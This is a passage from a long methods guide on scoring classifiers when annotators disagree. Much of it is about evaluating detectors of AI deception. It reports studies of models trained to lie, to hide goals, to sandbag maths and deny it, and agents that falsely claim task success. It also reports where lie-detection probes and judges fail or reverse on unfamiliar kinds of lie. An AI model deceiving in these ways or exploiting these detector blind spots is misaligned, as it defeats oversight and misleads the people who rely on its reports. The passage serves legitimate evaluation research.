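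Suppose that five annotators label ten items:

| Vote | Items | Cost of one mistake | Cost of getting them all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4 | log(6/1) = 1.79 | 7.17 |
| 4–1 | 3 | log(5/2) = 0.92 | 2.75 |
| 3–2 | 3 | log(4/3) = 0.29 | 0.86 |
| All | 10 | | 10.78 |

Two classifiers each get two items wrong, so both have an error rate of 20%. The excess cost is 0.58/10.78 = 5.3% if both mistakes are on 3–2 items and 3.58/10.78 = 33% if both are on unanimous items. The score also separates detectors C and D from the previous section. C, whose mistakes were all on contested transcripts, has an excess cost of 2.4%, while D, whose mistakes were all on unanimous ones, has an excess cost of 15.1%.

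Kang and Mussmann found a similar pattern in real data. On the Jigsaw comments, a simple toxicity classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and an excess cost of 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that annotators also disagreed about. A classifier for detecting injuries in photographs of turkeys had an error rate of 6.7% and an excess cost of 4.2%.

The exact value depends on the cost formula. The toxicity figure was 1.6% when Kang and Mussmann used the margin of the vote as the cost, and 0.9% when they used a cost based on entropy. With the logarithmic formula, a mistake on a unanimous item also has a higher cost when more people have labelled the item, at 2.40 for a 10–0 vote and 1.39 for 3–0. That seems reasonable, because ten matching votes are better evidence than three, but it means excess costs from test sets with different numbers of annotators aren't directly comparable.

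Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of using these costs to train a classifier, including giving high-cost items more weight, sampling them more often and training only on the highest-cost ones. None consistently lowered the classifier's excess cost. Weighting by cost reduced it by 14.5% on the turkey photographs, increased it by 6.6% on photographs of wild and cultivated plants, and made almost no difference on the toxicity data. Weighting helped more reliably on artificial data, where they had made the costs easy to predict from the input. They suggest that it helped less reliably on the real datasets because the costs there were harder to predict, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

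A language model's confidence seems to be a poor substitute for human votes when estimating the costs. On 500 Jigsaw comments, the correlation between costs based on a language model's confidence and costs based on human votes was only 0.09.

The main danger of the score is that it can make serious failures look minor. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and that 80 of these have 3–2 votes, because most of the deceptions are subtle. A detector that calls every transcript honest catches no deceptions, but its excess cost is only 4.9%. A detector that catches all 100 deceptions and wrongly flags 40 unanimously honest transcripts has an excess cost of 6.0%, so it ranks below the first detector, even though most companies would be delighted to have it.

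When Kang and Mussmann compared classifiers on Jigsaw, rankings by excess cost had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings by balanced accuracy and 0.02 with rankings by F2, which favours recall. They explain that the rarer class tended to contain the more contested items, so a classifier could do well on that class without reducing excess cost much.

Kang and Mussmann acknowledge another form of this danger. Items may be contested because they concern a group that few annotators belong to, and calling these items "low-cost" could excuse poor performance for that group. They recommend recruiting diverse annotators and checking whether costs are systematically lower for items about particular groups. They also note that an evaluator who knows the real cost of a mistake can use it in place of the votes. This is probably better for deception, because a subtle lie about a safety test could divide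 annotators and still do far more harm than a blatant one about a refund.

### When the choice of score changes the ranking

EXIST 2023, a contest on detecting sexism, shows how much can depend on the choice of score. Teams classified tweets as sexist or not, and each tweet had labels from six annotators (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*). Teams could submit yes-or-no answers, probabilities or both. The organisers scored the yes-or-no answers against the majority label, leaving out the 269 of 2,076 test tweets (13%) with tied votes. They scored the probabilities against each label's share of the votes, using a measure that gives more weight to rarer labels.

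| System | Rank against majority labels (67 entries) | F1 | Rank against vote shares (54 entries) | Normalized score against vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, three versions | 1st to 3rd | 0.80–0.81 | 14th to 16th | 0.60 |
| SINAI, third version | 11th | 0.77 | 1st | 0.64 |
| CIC-SDS.KN, second version | 6th | 0.78 | 5th | 0.62 |

The team Mario took the first three places when scored against the majority labels, but fell to 14th, 15th and 16th when scored against the vote shares. SINAI's best entry moved from 11th to first. Many teams had similar scores, so these changes in rank exaggerate the differences in score.

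In a third comparison, Plaza and colleagues scored the yes-or-no answers against the vote shares, treating each answer as a probability of 0 or 1, and Mario came first again. Its decisions were therefore good by either standard, so its fall must have come from its probabilities, which were probably too confident. Its cross-entropy, which rises sharply when a system is confident and the annotators disagree, was between 1.85 and 1.95, compared with 0.80 for SINAI's entry and 0.55 for a perfect prediction of the vote shares. If overconfidence was the cause, adjusting the probabilities might have fixed much of the problem without changing any decisions.

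A system could still score well on the vote-share measure by predicting only the majority's answer. The organisers calculated that a system which always gave that answer with complete confidence would have had a normalized score of 0.69. None of the submitted systems reached this, including those that tried to predict the vote shares. Plaza and colleagues caution that scores for yes-or-no answers and for probabilities aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that the teams could have improved their scores as much by predicting the majority's answer more accurately as by estimating disagreement better.

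The enthymeme models differed in the opposite way. Pastor and Oostdijk could not get any of their fine-tuned models much above an F1 of 0.67, whatever data or features they added. One model, which predicts the probability of each possible vote count from zero to five, matched the text-only baseline on macro-F1 but did better on every measure of the shape of the vote distribution. It can distinguish a tweet that will probably split readers 3–2 from one that readers will probably agree on, even when it can't tell which label they will choose. A model that predicts only a single probability would give both tweets about 0.5. Comparing the models only by F1 would have led to the conclusion that the extra information in the votes was useless.

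Sometimes the choice of score doesn't change the conclusion. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, whether scored against majority labels or estimated vote shares. In Kang and Mussmann's tests, rankings by excess cost and by error rate were also very similar, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. An evaluator who has the votes can compute several scores with little extra work, and a ranking that holds under all of them is more convincing.

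### How many annotators each item needs

All of these scores depend on votes, and votes from a few people are noisy. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a transcript deceptive. Three annotators can't produce a 60% share, and there is a 28% chance that they will all agree, which would make the item look uncontested. A detector that outputs exactly 0.6 is correct, but its expected soft accuracy is only 0.77 with three annotators, 0.88 with ten, and 0.91 with twenty.

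With very few votes, soft accuracy can even give the worse detector a higher score. If one person labels each transcript of this kind, a detector that outputs 0.6 has an expected soft accuracy of 0.52, while one that outputs 1.0 has 0.60. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the detector's probabilities and the vote shares, avoids this problem because its expected value is best when the detector outputs the true share, however few people vote.

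Evaluators can also correct the vote shares. Hakimi and colleagues had only three votes for most of their test comments, so they used a statistical model to estimate the underlying share for each. If every share is equally likely before the votes are counted, a 3–0 vote gives an estimate of 80% and a 2–1 vote gives 60%. This avoids treating three matching votes as proof that everyone would agree, though it can't add information missing from the votes.

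The alternative is to collect more votes per item, which on a fixed budget means labelling fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with simulations based on five real sets of labels, including toxic comments and chatbot safety ratings. They simulated a group of annotators and two models, one that answered as the annotators would and one with a controlled amount of noise added. They then checked which combinations of items and annotators could reliably show that the first model was better, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from one to 500 annotators per item.

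Whether it was better to add items or annotators depended on the score. *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty's (2026) summary of the results for Google Research, reports that adding items generally helped more for accuracy against the majority label, while adding annotators per item helped more for total variation, which is the average Manhattan distance. On every dataset, about 1,000 labels were enough with at least one score. The sufficient design with the fewest labels nearly always had more than ten annotators per item, and the usual one to five were often too few. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* adds that total variation needed the fewest labels.

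These numbers may not apply directly to a deception detector. In the simulation, each model gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so adding annotators reduced the noise in both the labels and the models' answers. A detector that outputs one fixed probability per item has no such noise in its answers, so it might need fewer annotators.

Other studies differ on how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a stable ranking of systems, one rating for each of n documents worked better than two ratings for each of n/2. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a second rating adds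 little information about how opinions are distributed, and ranking systems by average quality doesn't require that information.

Most of the simulations also draw new annotators for each item, but a real annotator labels many items and may be strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits and found that more annotators were needed. The best number per item rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and, with a different score, from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety.

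Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, asked a related question about training data. Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI with labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per item. Moving from majority labels to 100 votes improved both the match between the model's probabilities and the vote shares (measured by a divergence related to Jensen–Shannon) and the entropy correlation. The middle columns show how much of each improvement a smaller group achieved:

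| Annotators per item | Gain in matching vote shares | Gain in entropy correlation | Correlation of the group's entropy with that of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 0.85 |

Three annotators gave most of the improvement in matching vote shares, but only half of the improvement in recognising which items divide people. Kohli found a similar gap on chatbot safety ratings, where three annotators gave 90% of the first improvement and 62% of the second. The experiment kept the set of items fixed, so it doesn't show how to divide a budget between items and annotators. The last column is relevant to test sets, because it describes the votes and not the models. It shows that entropy from three votes is a poor guide to which items are really contested.

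For rare behaviour, the advice to use more annotators per item conflicts with the need for enough positive items. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 labels and 10% of transcripts are deceptive. With one annotator per transcript, the test set has about 100 deceptive transcripts, and a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, as before. With twenty annotators per transcript, the evaluator learns much more about how people judge each transcript, but the test set has only 50 transcripts, about five of them deceptive, and the standard error rises to 18 points.

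A sensible compromise is to label many transcripts with about three annotators and then collect more votes on some of them. Those should include a random sample of the unanimous transcripts as well as the ones on which the first three annotators split, because more than a quarter of the transcripts that divide people 60–40 will look unanimous at first.

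## Testing on slices chosen in advance

The items in a test set differ in more than how annotators voted on them. For example, a set of AI transcripts may come from several models and contain both outright falsehoods and careful omissions, some made in one line and others over dozens of turns. A detector can do well on some of these slices and fail on others, and a score for the whole set doesn't show this, even if it takes every vote into account.

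Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse a lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so the classifier did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification because the labels don't record the groups that matter.

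*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which applies a similar idea to language software. The tester lists abilities that the software needs, such as understanding negation, and writes a small set of tests for each. Some tests change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and check that the output stays the same. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

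### Choosing the slices

For a deception detector, an evaluator might start with five properties. The "suspect model" is the model that wrote the transcript.

| Property | Possible slices | What a low score on one slice could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator agreement | 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 | On 5–0 items, the detector is making clear mistakes |
| Type of deception | False statement, omission, denial of knowledge, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task) | It recognises only some forms of deception |
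| Suspect model | Each model or model family | It depends on one model's style or activations |
| Length | Short, medium, long | It misses evidence in long transcripts, or uses length as a clue |
| Whether known facts expose the lie | Yes, no | It checks facts and can't detect other lies |

The evaluator should choose the slices before seeing the detector's results. Five properties with three levels each give 15 slices, or 243 if the evaluator combines all five. Searching through these afterwards would turn up large differences by chance, so any pattern found that way needs to be confirmed on new data.

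Combining properties also leaves fewer examples in each slice. If the test set has 100 deceptive transcripts, each of the 243 combinations contains, on average, less than one of them. It is better to combine only the properties needed to answer a particular question.

Cooney and colleagues found that their lie detectors were much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. The median balanced accuracy of an older probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of a new probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. But the trained models also told different lies. They concealed hidden habits and knowledge, while the prompted models gave false answers to trivia questions. To separate the effect of training from that of the kind of lie, the researchers prompted ordinary models to tell one of the trained models' lies, that they didn't know the user's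 gender. The older probe did poorly on this slice too, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its accuracy had fallen because the models were trained to lie.

A slice defined by type of deception also needs honest transcripts to compare with the lies, and the score depends on which ones are used. Cooney and colleagues asked the models that hide the user's gender whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, which the models did not know. A detector that flags every denial of knowledge would catch all the lies about gender but wrongly flag these honest answers. If the honest transcripts were ordinary conversations about cooking, the same detector would get a perfect score.

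It can be hard to guess which property will matter. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained simple text classifiers to detect customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. One classifier had an average AUROC of 0.91 on agents from a model family that it hadn't seen in training. When it was trained only on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.67. An evaluator who had sliced only by model family would have concluded that the classifier generalised well.

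Researchers broadly agree that this kind of test is necessary. At a February 2026 workshop, 12 of the 15 participants who voted on the question called it essential to document how a detector performs on unfamiliar kinds of data, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026).

### Two datasets behind one average

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best detector of lies by AI models. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. The organisers, Cadenza Labs and NDIF, announced in *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) that the final ranking would use the average AUROC over several held-out test sets, so detectors had to work on different kinds of lie and different models. During the contest, a public leaderboard scored entries on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with transcripts from three model families.

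EleutherAI, a research group that led the leaderboard for most of the month, published a retrospective with scores for each dataset. The table compares EleutherAI's best detector that used only the conversation text with the organisers' baseline, which was a language-model judge.

| Detector | Score | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | AUROC | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Baseline judge | Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
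| EleutherAI | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EleutherAI | Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The baseline judge's mean AUROC was 0.758, which is far from its score on either dataset. It ranked the transcripts in Iris almost perfectly and did little better than guessing on Notus. The mean also depends on how many datasets of each kind the organisers include. With three datasets like Iris and one like Notus, the same judge would have averaged 0.86.

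EleutherAI improved the mean AUROC by 0.168. Nearly all of this came from Notus, where AUROC rose by 0.33. On Iris it rose by only 0.005, because the baseline was already close to the maximum.

Iris looks harder when scored by balanced accuracy. The baseline judge reached only 0.82 because its threshold was badly placed, even though it ranked lies above honest answers. The leaderboard used balanced accuracy for the first three weeks and then switched to AUROC, which matched the announced final ranking but made Iris seem to have less room for improvement. EleutherAI argues that the baseline had practically solved Iris by AUROC, so good results on it mean little. That is fair for comparing rankings, but a company that needs a yes or no for each transcript would still have had to fix the threshold.

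Performance also varied by suspect model. One of the baseline probes had a mean AUROC of 0.63 over both datasets, but on Iris alone it scored 0.99 for Qwen, 0.75 for Gemma and 0.48 for Nemotron. A company might have been happy to use this probe to monitor Qwen, but it did no better than chance on Nemotron.

These slices show where a detector failed but not why. The teams didn't know what Notus contained, and it may have differed from Iris in several ways at once. EleutherAI also found that the leaderboard had become a poor guide for choosing among its own detectors, because two versions could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC there and behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It therefore assembled its own test set of 28 datasets with 6,168 rows, or about 220 per dataset. They included factual lies, denials of knowledge, secret-keeping, sandbagging, concealment by agents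 and hallucinations.

After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on these datasets. Each did very well on some kinds of deception, but on at least one unfamiliar dataset it gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers, by a statistically significant margin. With so many datasets, some of these reversals could be luck. A probe whose scores were unrelated to deception on all 28 datasets would have about a 50% chance of at least one significant reversal at the usual 5% level. The chance of all five such probes reversing would be about 3% if they were independent, but EleutherAI's probably weren't, because it trained most of its probes in the same way on the same data.

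A developer can't fix such a probe by inverting its scores, because it would then fail on the datasets where it now works. EleutherAI's final entry used only one linear probe, and only when a transcript contained tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

### Scores by type of lie

Other studies have found the same kind of reversal, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, groups lies by what the model lies about and why. Existing detectors systematically failed on some groups, especially where the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. When Llama 3.3 70B falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, one probe had an AUROC of 0.12.

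Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on other lies and tested them on four groups from Liars' Bench, all by the model Mistral-Small-3.1 24B. At the earlier of the two layers they examined, the logistic regression probe had these AUROCs:

- 0.76 when the model made false claims about itself, for example about whether it was human
- 0.64 when it chose wrong answers to hazardous questions
- 0.40 when it denied knowing the user's gender
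- 0.14 when it denied having hazardous knowledge

The probe was useful for lies about the model itself, but for denials of hazardous knowledge it scored the honest answer higher in 86% of pairs. Its average was 0.49, about what guessing would produce. The model's activations contained usable information about those denials. Moustafa and colleagues trained another probe on half of the same group, using activations during a follow-up question, and it reached 0.94 on the other half.

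Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested several suspect models as well as several types of lie. They trained probes on transcripts in which the system prompt told the model to lie about simple facts. On new transcripts of this kind, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99. On unfamiliar types of lie, the average was 0.67:

| Type of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
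|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| The same, replies that only deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| False claims about itself | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

Even a fairly narrow slice can hide a difference in performance. The probe for Qwen scored 0.87 on denials of hazardous knowledge, but 0.62 on the replies that contained only a denial. Much of the higher score presumably came from what the other replies added to the denial.

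Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. The results for the model's false claims about itself fit this explanation, since prompts in that group can also tell the model to lie, and Llama's probe transferred best to that group.

More training data sometimes made the problem worse. When Goyal and colleagues increased the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000, the average AUROC of probes with full access to the model rose by 0.053 on the familiar type of lie and fell by 0.027 on unfamiliar types. A team that tested only on the familiar type would have thought the extra data had helped. However, more data did improve the results on unfamiliar lies for 4 of the 11 combinations of suspect model and test set.

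Training on several types of lie doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and one on all three. At the earlier layer, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting the model's false claims about itself, while training on omissions worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge. The probe trained on all three was not the best on any group. But they used only 1,000 of these examples and one suspect model, and did no significance tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 153,000 training transcripts from 28 sources, and their probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as they added more transcripts from every source. Mixing types may therefore help only with more data or more complex probes.

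### Control slices

A detector can also score well on a slice for the wrong reason. In EleutherAI's method, a judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then checks the reply's claims. This works well if the lie contradicts common knowledge, as most lies in the contest's development data did. EleutherAI classified 21 of the 23 development datasets as terse factual lies, such as a claim that hydrogen has the atomic number 2. But checking such a claim doesn't show what the suspect model believed.

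A control slice tests whether a detector relies on something other than the evidence it is supposed to use, by removing that evidence. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Since every reply was identical, a detector that relied only on the replies would have an AUROC of 0.5.

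Three judges from different model families scored between 0.66 and 0.76. With 60 items of each kind, the standard error is about 0.05, so even the lowest score is clearly above chance. The differences between the judges may just be sampling error.

To find the cause, EleutherAI then removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B only whether it knew the answer to the question. Its answer predicted Gemma's knowledge about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions with the same result for Qwen, the judges' ability to separate lies from honest replies was indistinguishable from chance. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge as a proxy for Gemma's, which works because language models learn from much of the same text.

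This proxy can be a good way to catch a liar. If a geography teacher claims not to know the capital of France, we can tell she is probably lying without studying her face. The proxy is useful as long as the judge and the suspect model have similar knowledge. But it would wrongly flag an honest model whose developer had removed the relevant knowledge, and it can't help detect a hidden goal that the judge has no information about. When EleutherAI used denials about the model itself, with no outside facts to check, the judges did no better than chance.

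Other control slices remove the shortcut and keep the evidence. In one from *Telling FIBS*, two models deny having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues' activation probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probe might have been detecting which model it was reading rather than the lie, so the researchers also asked each of eight models about the goal it had and goals it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them.

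Advani used a comparison of this kind to explain why language-model judges did badly at recognising false claims of success. The judges assessed whether an agent had completed its task. Every agent in the comparison had failed, but some reported the failure and others claimed success. A judge that checked the outcome would have given both groups similar scores, for an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges usually accepted the claims of success.

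If the deceptive transcripts are longer on average, a detector can score well by counting words. Evaluators can control for length when they build the dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, balanced their training data so that neither length nor the number of messages would predict the label. An evaluator who can't do this can instead measure the AUROC of length alone on each slice.

### How many items a slice needs

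Suppose that a slice has 20 deceptive transcripts and the detector catches 16, for a recall of 80%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true recalls that are reasonably consistent with this result. For recall r on n deceptive items,

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 0.8 and n = 20, it runs from 58% to 92%. The detector might miss two lies in five or one in twelve.

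| Deceptive items in the slice | 95% interval for a recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

Estimating the share of deceptive items a detector catches to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 deceptive items, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 250. The evaluator also needs enough honest items to measure false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest items in each slice.

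These calculations assume that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Goyal and colleagues had more than 5,000 transcripts of instructed lying and honest answers for each model, but these came from only about 450 statements. If m transcripts share each prompt, and the detector's results on them have a correlation of c, then n transcripts provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. For example, 100 lies from 20 prompts, with five lies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to 100/3, or about 33, independent lies.

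Random sampling can require many transcripts. If 10% of transcripts are deceptive and five types of deception are equally common, an evaluator needs about 3,000 transcripts to get 60 deceptive ones of each type. The evaluator can collect fewer by deliberately looking for the rare types, then weighting the results by how common each type is in real use. For example, if omissions make up half of the deceptive transcripts in a test set but a tenth in real use, and the rest are false statements, the two types need different weights. If recall is 0.40 on omissions and 0.90 on false statements, recall on the test set is 0.65, but the weighted estimate for real use is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85.

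Some slices will still be too small. Advani had only 15 false claims of success in telecom tasks and left telecom out of the main test of transfer between domains. Leaving it out is sensible, as long as nobody takes the missing score as evidence that the detector works on telecom tasks.

### Reporting the worst slice

Evaluators often report the lowest slice score beside the average. This is useful because a detector that misses every omission offers no protection against a model that deceives by omission. But the lowest score is also the one most likely to be low by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80% on all ten slices, each with 20 deceptive transcripts. The lowest measured recall will be about 66% on average. With 100 deceptive transcripts per slice, it will be about 74%. Adding slices also tends to lower the minimum, even if the detector hasn't changed.

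The slice that scores worst can also change from one test to the next. If true recall is 60% on one slice and 80% on the other nine, with 20 deceptive transcripts in each, the weak slice will have the sole lowest score in only about 61% of tests. In about a quarter of tests, another slice will score lower, and a developer could then spend a month improving the detector on a slice where true recall is 80% instead of the one where it is 60%.

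It helps to set a minimum slice size in advance and to publish each slice's interval and number of items beside its score. The evaluator can also collect new transcripts for the worst slice and retest the detector on them. If the low score was mostly bad luck, it will probably rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

A low score can also come from wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled items in a part of Liars' Bench where models face harmful requests, which may partly explain reversed scores there. The lowest AUROC among Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it. They argue that the probe was probably working, because the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

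That explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the low score. When Cooney and colleagues gave models of this type unfamiliar maths problems, the models wrote about underperforming on purpose in 94% of cases, so the goal seemed to be represented in the models while they did maths. It may not have been when they were only asked about it. An evaluator who suspected this in advance could have made separate slices for questions asked after a maths problem and questions asked without one.

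## Finding what the errors have in common

Slices chosen in advance only reveal failures that the evaluator thought to look for. To find others, the evaluator can look for what the detector's mistakes have in common, either by reading them and sorting them into kinds or by using software that searches for groups of similar items with high error rates. Both methods can turn up coincidental patterns, so the evaluator also needs a way to check them.

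### Error analysis by hand

*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), a study of research on text-generating software, defines an error analysis as a formalised procedure in which annotators identify and categorise errors. Picking out a few striking mistakes doesn't meet this definition, and striking mistakes may not be typical. An evaluator comparing several detectors could work like this:

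1. Run all the detectors on the same items, and group the errors by which detectors made them.
2. Draw a random sample of errors from each group, and add a random sample of items that the detectors classified correctly.
3. Read some of the errors and write a list of categories, with a definition and an example for each.
4. Have two people assign categories to the whole sample independently, without knowing which items are errors.
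5. Measure how often the two people agree, and rewrite any category on which they often disagree.

Grouping the errors can help show whether detectors A and B are the same detector with two thresholds, which the four counts could not settle. A missed 20 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and B missed 40. If only their thresholds differ, B must have missed every transcript that A missed. If they have only 8 misses in common, about what chance would produce, the detectors have different weaknesses. A company that ran both would then catch 92 of the 100 deceptions, with at most 45 false alarms.

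Calculating the error rate for one kind of item requires looking at correctly classified items as well as errors. Suppose that a detector gets 400 of 4,000 transcripts wrong, and that 40 of 100 sampled errors involve role-play. Whether role-play is a weakness for the detector depends on how common it is in the full set. If 10 of 100 sampled correctly classified transcripts also involve role-play, the full set has about 160 role-play transcripts that the detector got wrong and 360 that it got right, so its error rate is about 31% on role-play and 7% on everything else. If 40 of the 100 correctly classified transcripts involve role-play, its error rate is about 10% on both role-play and everything else.

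Categories often overlap, and the rule for choosing between them can determine the result. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a language model sorted the reasoning failures of 12 other models by applying tests in a fixed order. Half of the failures fitted more than one category. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models, and one category's share of the failures varied by fifty percentage points across all six possible orders. Letting coders assign several categories to an item avoids this problem.

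Some errors come from the dataset, not the model. The same study found that two translated problems lacked an essential clause, so the models had solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. The judge had counted this as bad reasoning. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which built a list of error types from 83 models and 35 datasets, also warns that a wrong answer may come from formatting or from noise in the dataset. The list of categories therefore needs to include faulty items and wrong labels. Recording the annotators' votes beside each error also makes it possible to compare the coders' results for contested and unanimous items.

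### Sexist comments in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, carried out much of this procedure on models that detect sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in that dialect. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. Carelessness probably explains little of this, because every annotator correctly labeled at least 95% of the hidden test comments, which had clear answers. But they had different standards. In the Moroccan group, one annotator labeled 33% of the comments sexist and another labeled 55%.

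Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with two smaller Arabic encoder models, AraBERT and MARBERT. They trained the encoders on about 4,600 of the comments, and gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples. On the 1,347 test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 and AraBERT had 0.771. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.053, but it included zero when the researchers combined each model's repeated runs into one decision per comment.

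Despite these similar scores, the models made different kinds of mistakes. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set, compared with 42–58% for the encoders. On the full test set, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 206 comments as sexist and missed 64 that were. A website that used it to delete comments would mostly get complaints from people whose harmless comments had been deleted. With an encoder, more of the sexist comments would stay up.

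All three models were wrong more often on comments where the annotators disagreed (30–45%) than on unanimous ones (9–23%). When the annotators disagree, one of the three differs from the majority label, so an error rate of about a third on these comments is no worse than a typical annotator's. However, based on the published figures, roughly half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were on unanimous comments, so they can't be attributed to annotator disagreement.

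The votes also show how readily each model labeled comments sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra applied the label to 51–59% of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist, and missed only 3–11% of those that all three had. The encoders missed 31–56% of the comments that two annotators had called sexist and 12–26% of those that all three had. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed about 84% of the time with the two annotators who used the sexist label most, and 73% of the time with the one who used it least. Its standard was therefore close to that of some annotators.

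To find out what kinds of comments were involved, Bazaid and Zubiaga coded 245 errors by AraBERT, MARBERT and two versions of GPT-5.6 Terra, one prompted with examples and one without. They grouped the errors by which of these four systems had made them:

| Which systems were wrong | Comments | Most common categories |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPT versions wrongly flagged the comment, both encoders were right | 89 | Religious or modesty advice (35), neutral debate about gender roles, money or law (22), attacks on one particular woman (12) |
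| Both encoders missed the sexism, both GPT versions were right | 73 | Sexist generalisation inside a longer comment (21), prescribed or "benevolent" gender roles (20), victim-blaming (9), sarcasm, metaphor or an insult to one woman (9) |
| All four | 48 | Attacks on one particular woman (11), insulting generalisations that the majority had called not sexist (11) |
| Smaller groups with the reverse patterns | 35 | |

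GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged a comment telling a "sister" that wearing the hijab is a religious obligation. All three annotators had labeled it not sexist, as they had 23 of the 35 comments in that category. The encoders missed a comment by a self-described pharmacist, who wrote that most psychiatric drugs are taken by "spinsters and divorced women". They were trained on a few thousand comments and may have missed this one because it contains no obvious term of abuse.

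All four systems missed 14 sexist comments. Six of these were sexist only in the context of the video or the surrounding thread, so nobody could have judged them from the text alone. All four systems also misclassified 19 insulting generalisations about women that the majority of annotators had called not sexist, though one annotator had called 14 of these sexist.

### Testing an explanation for the errors

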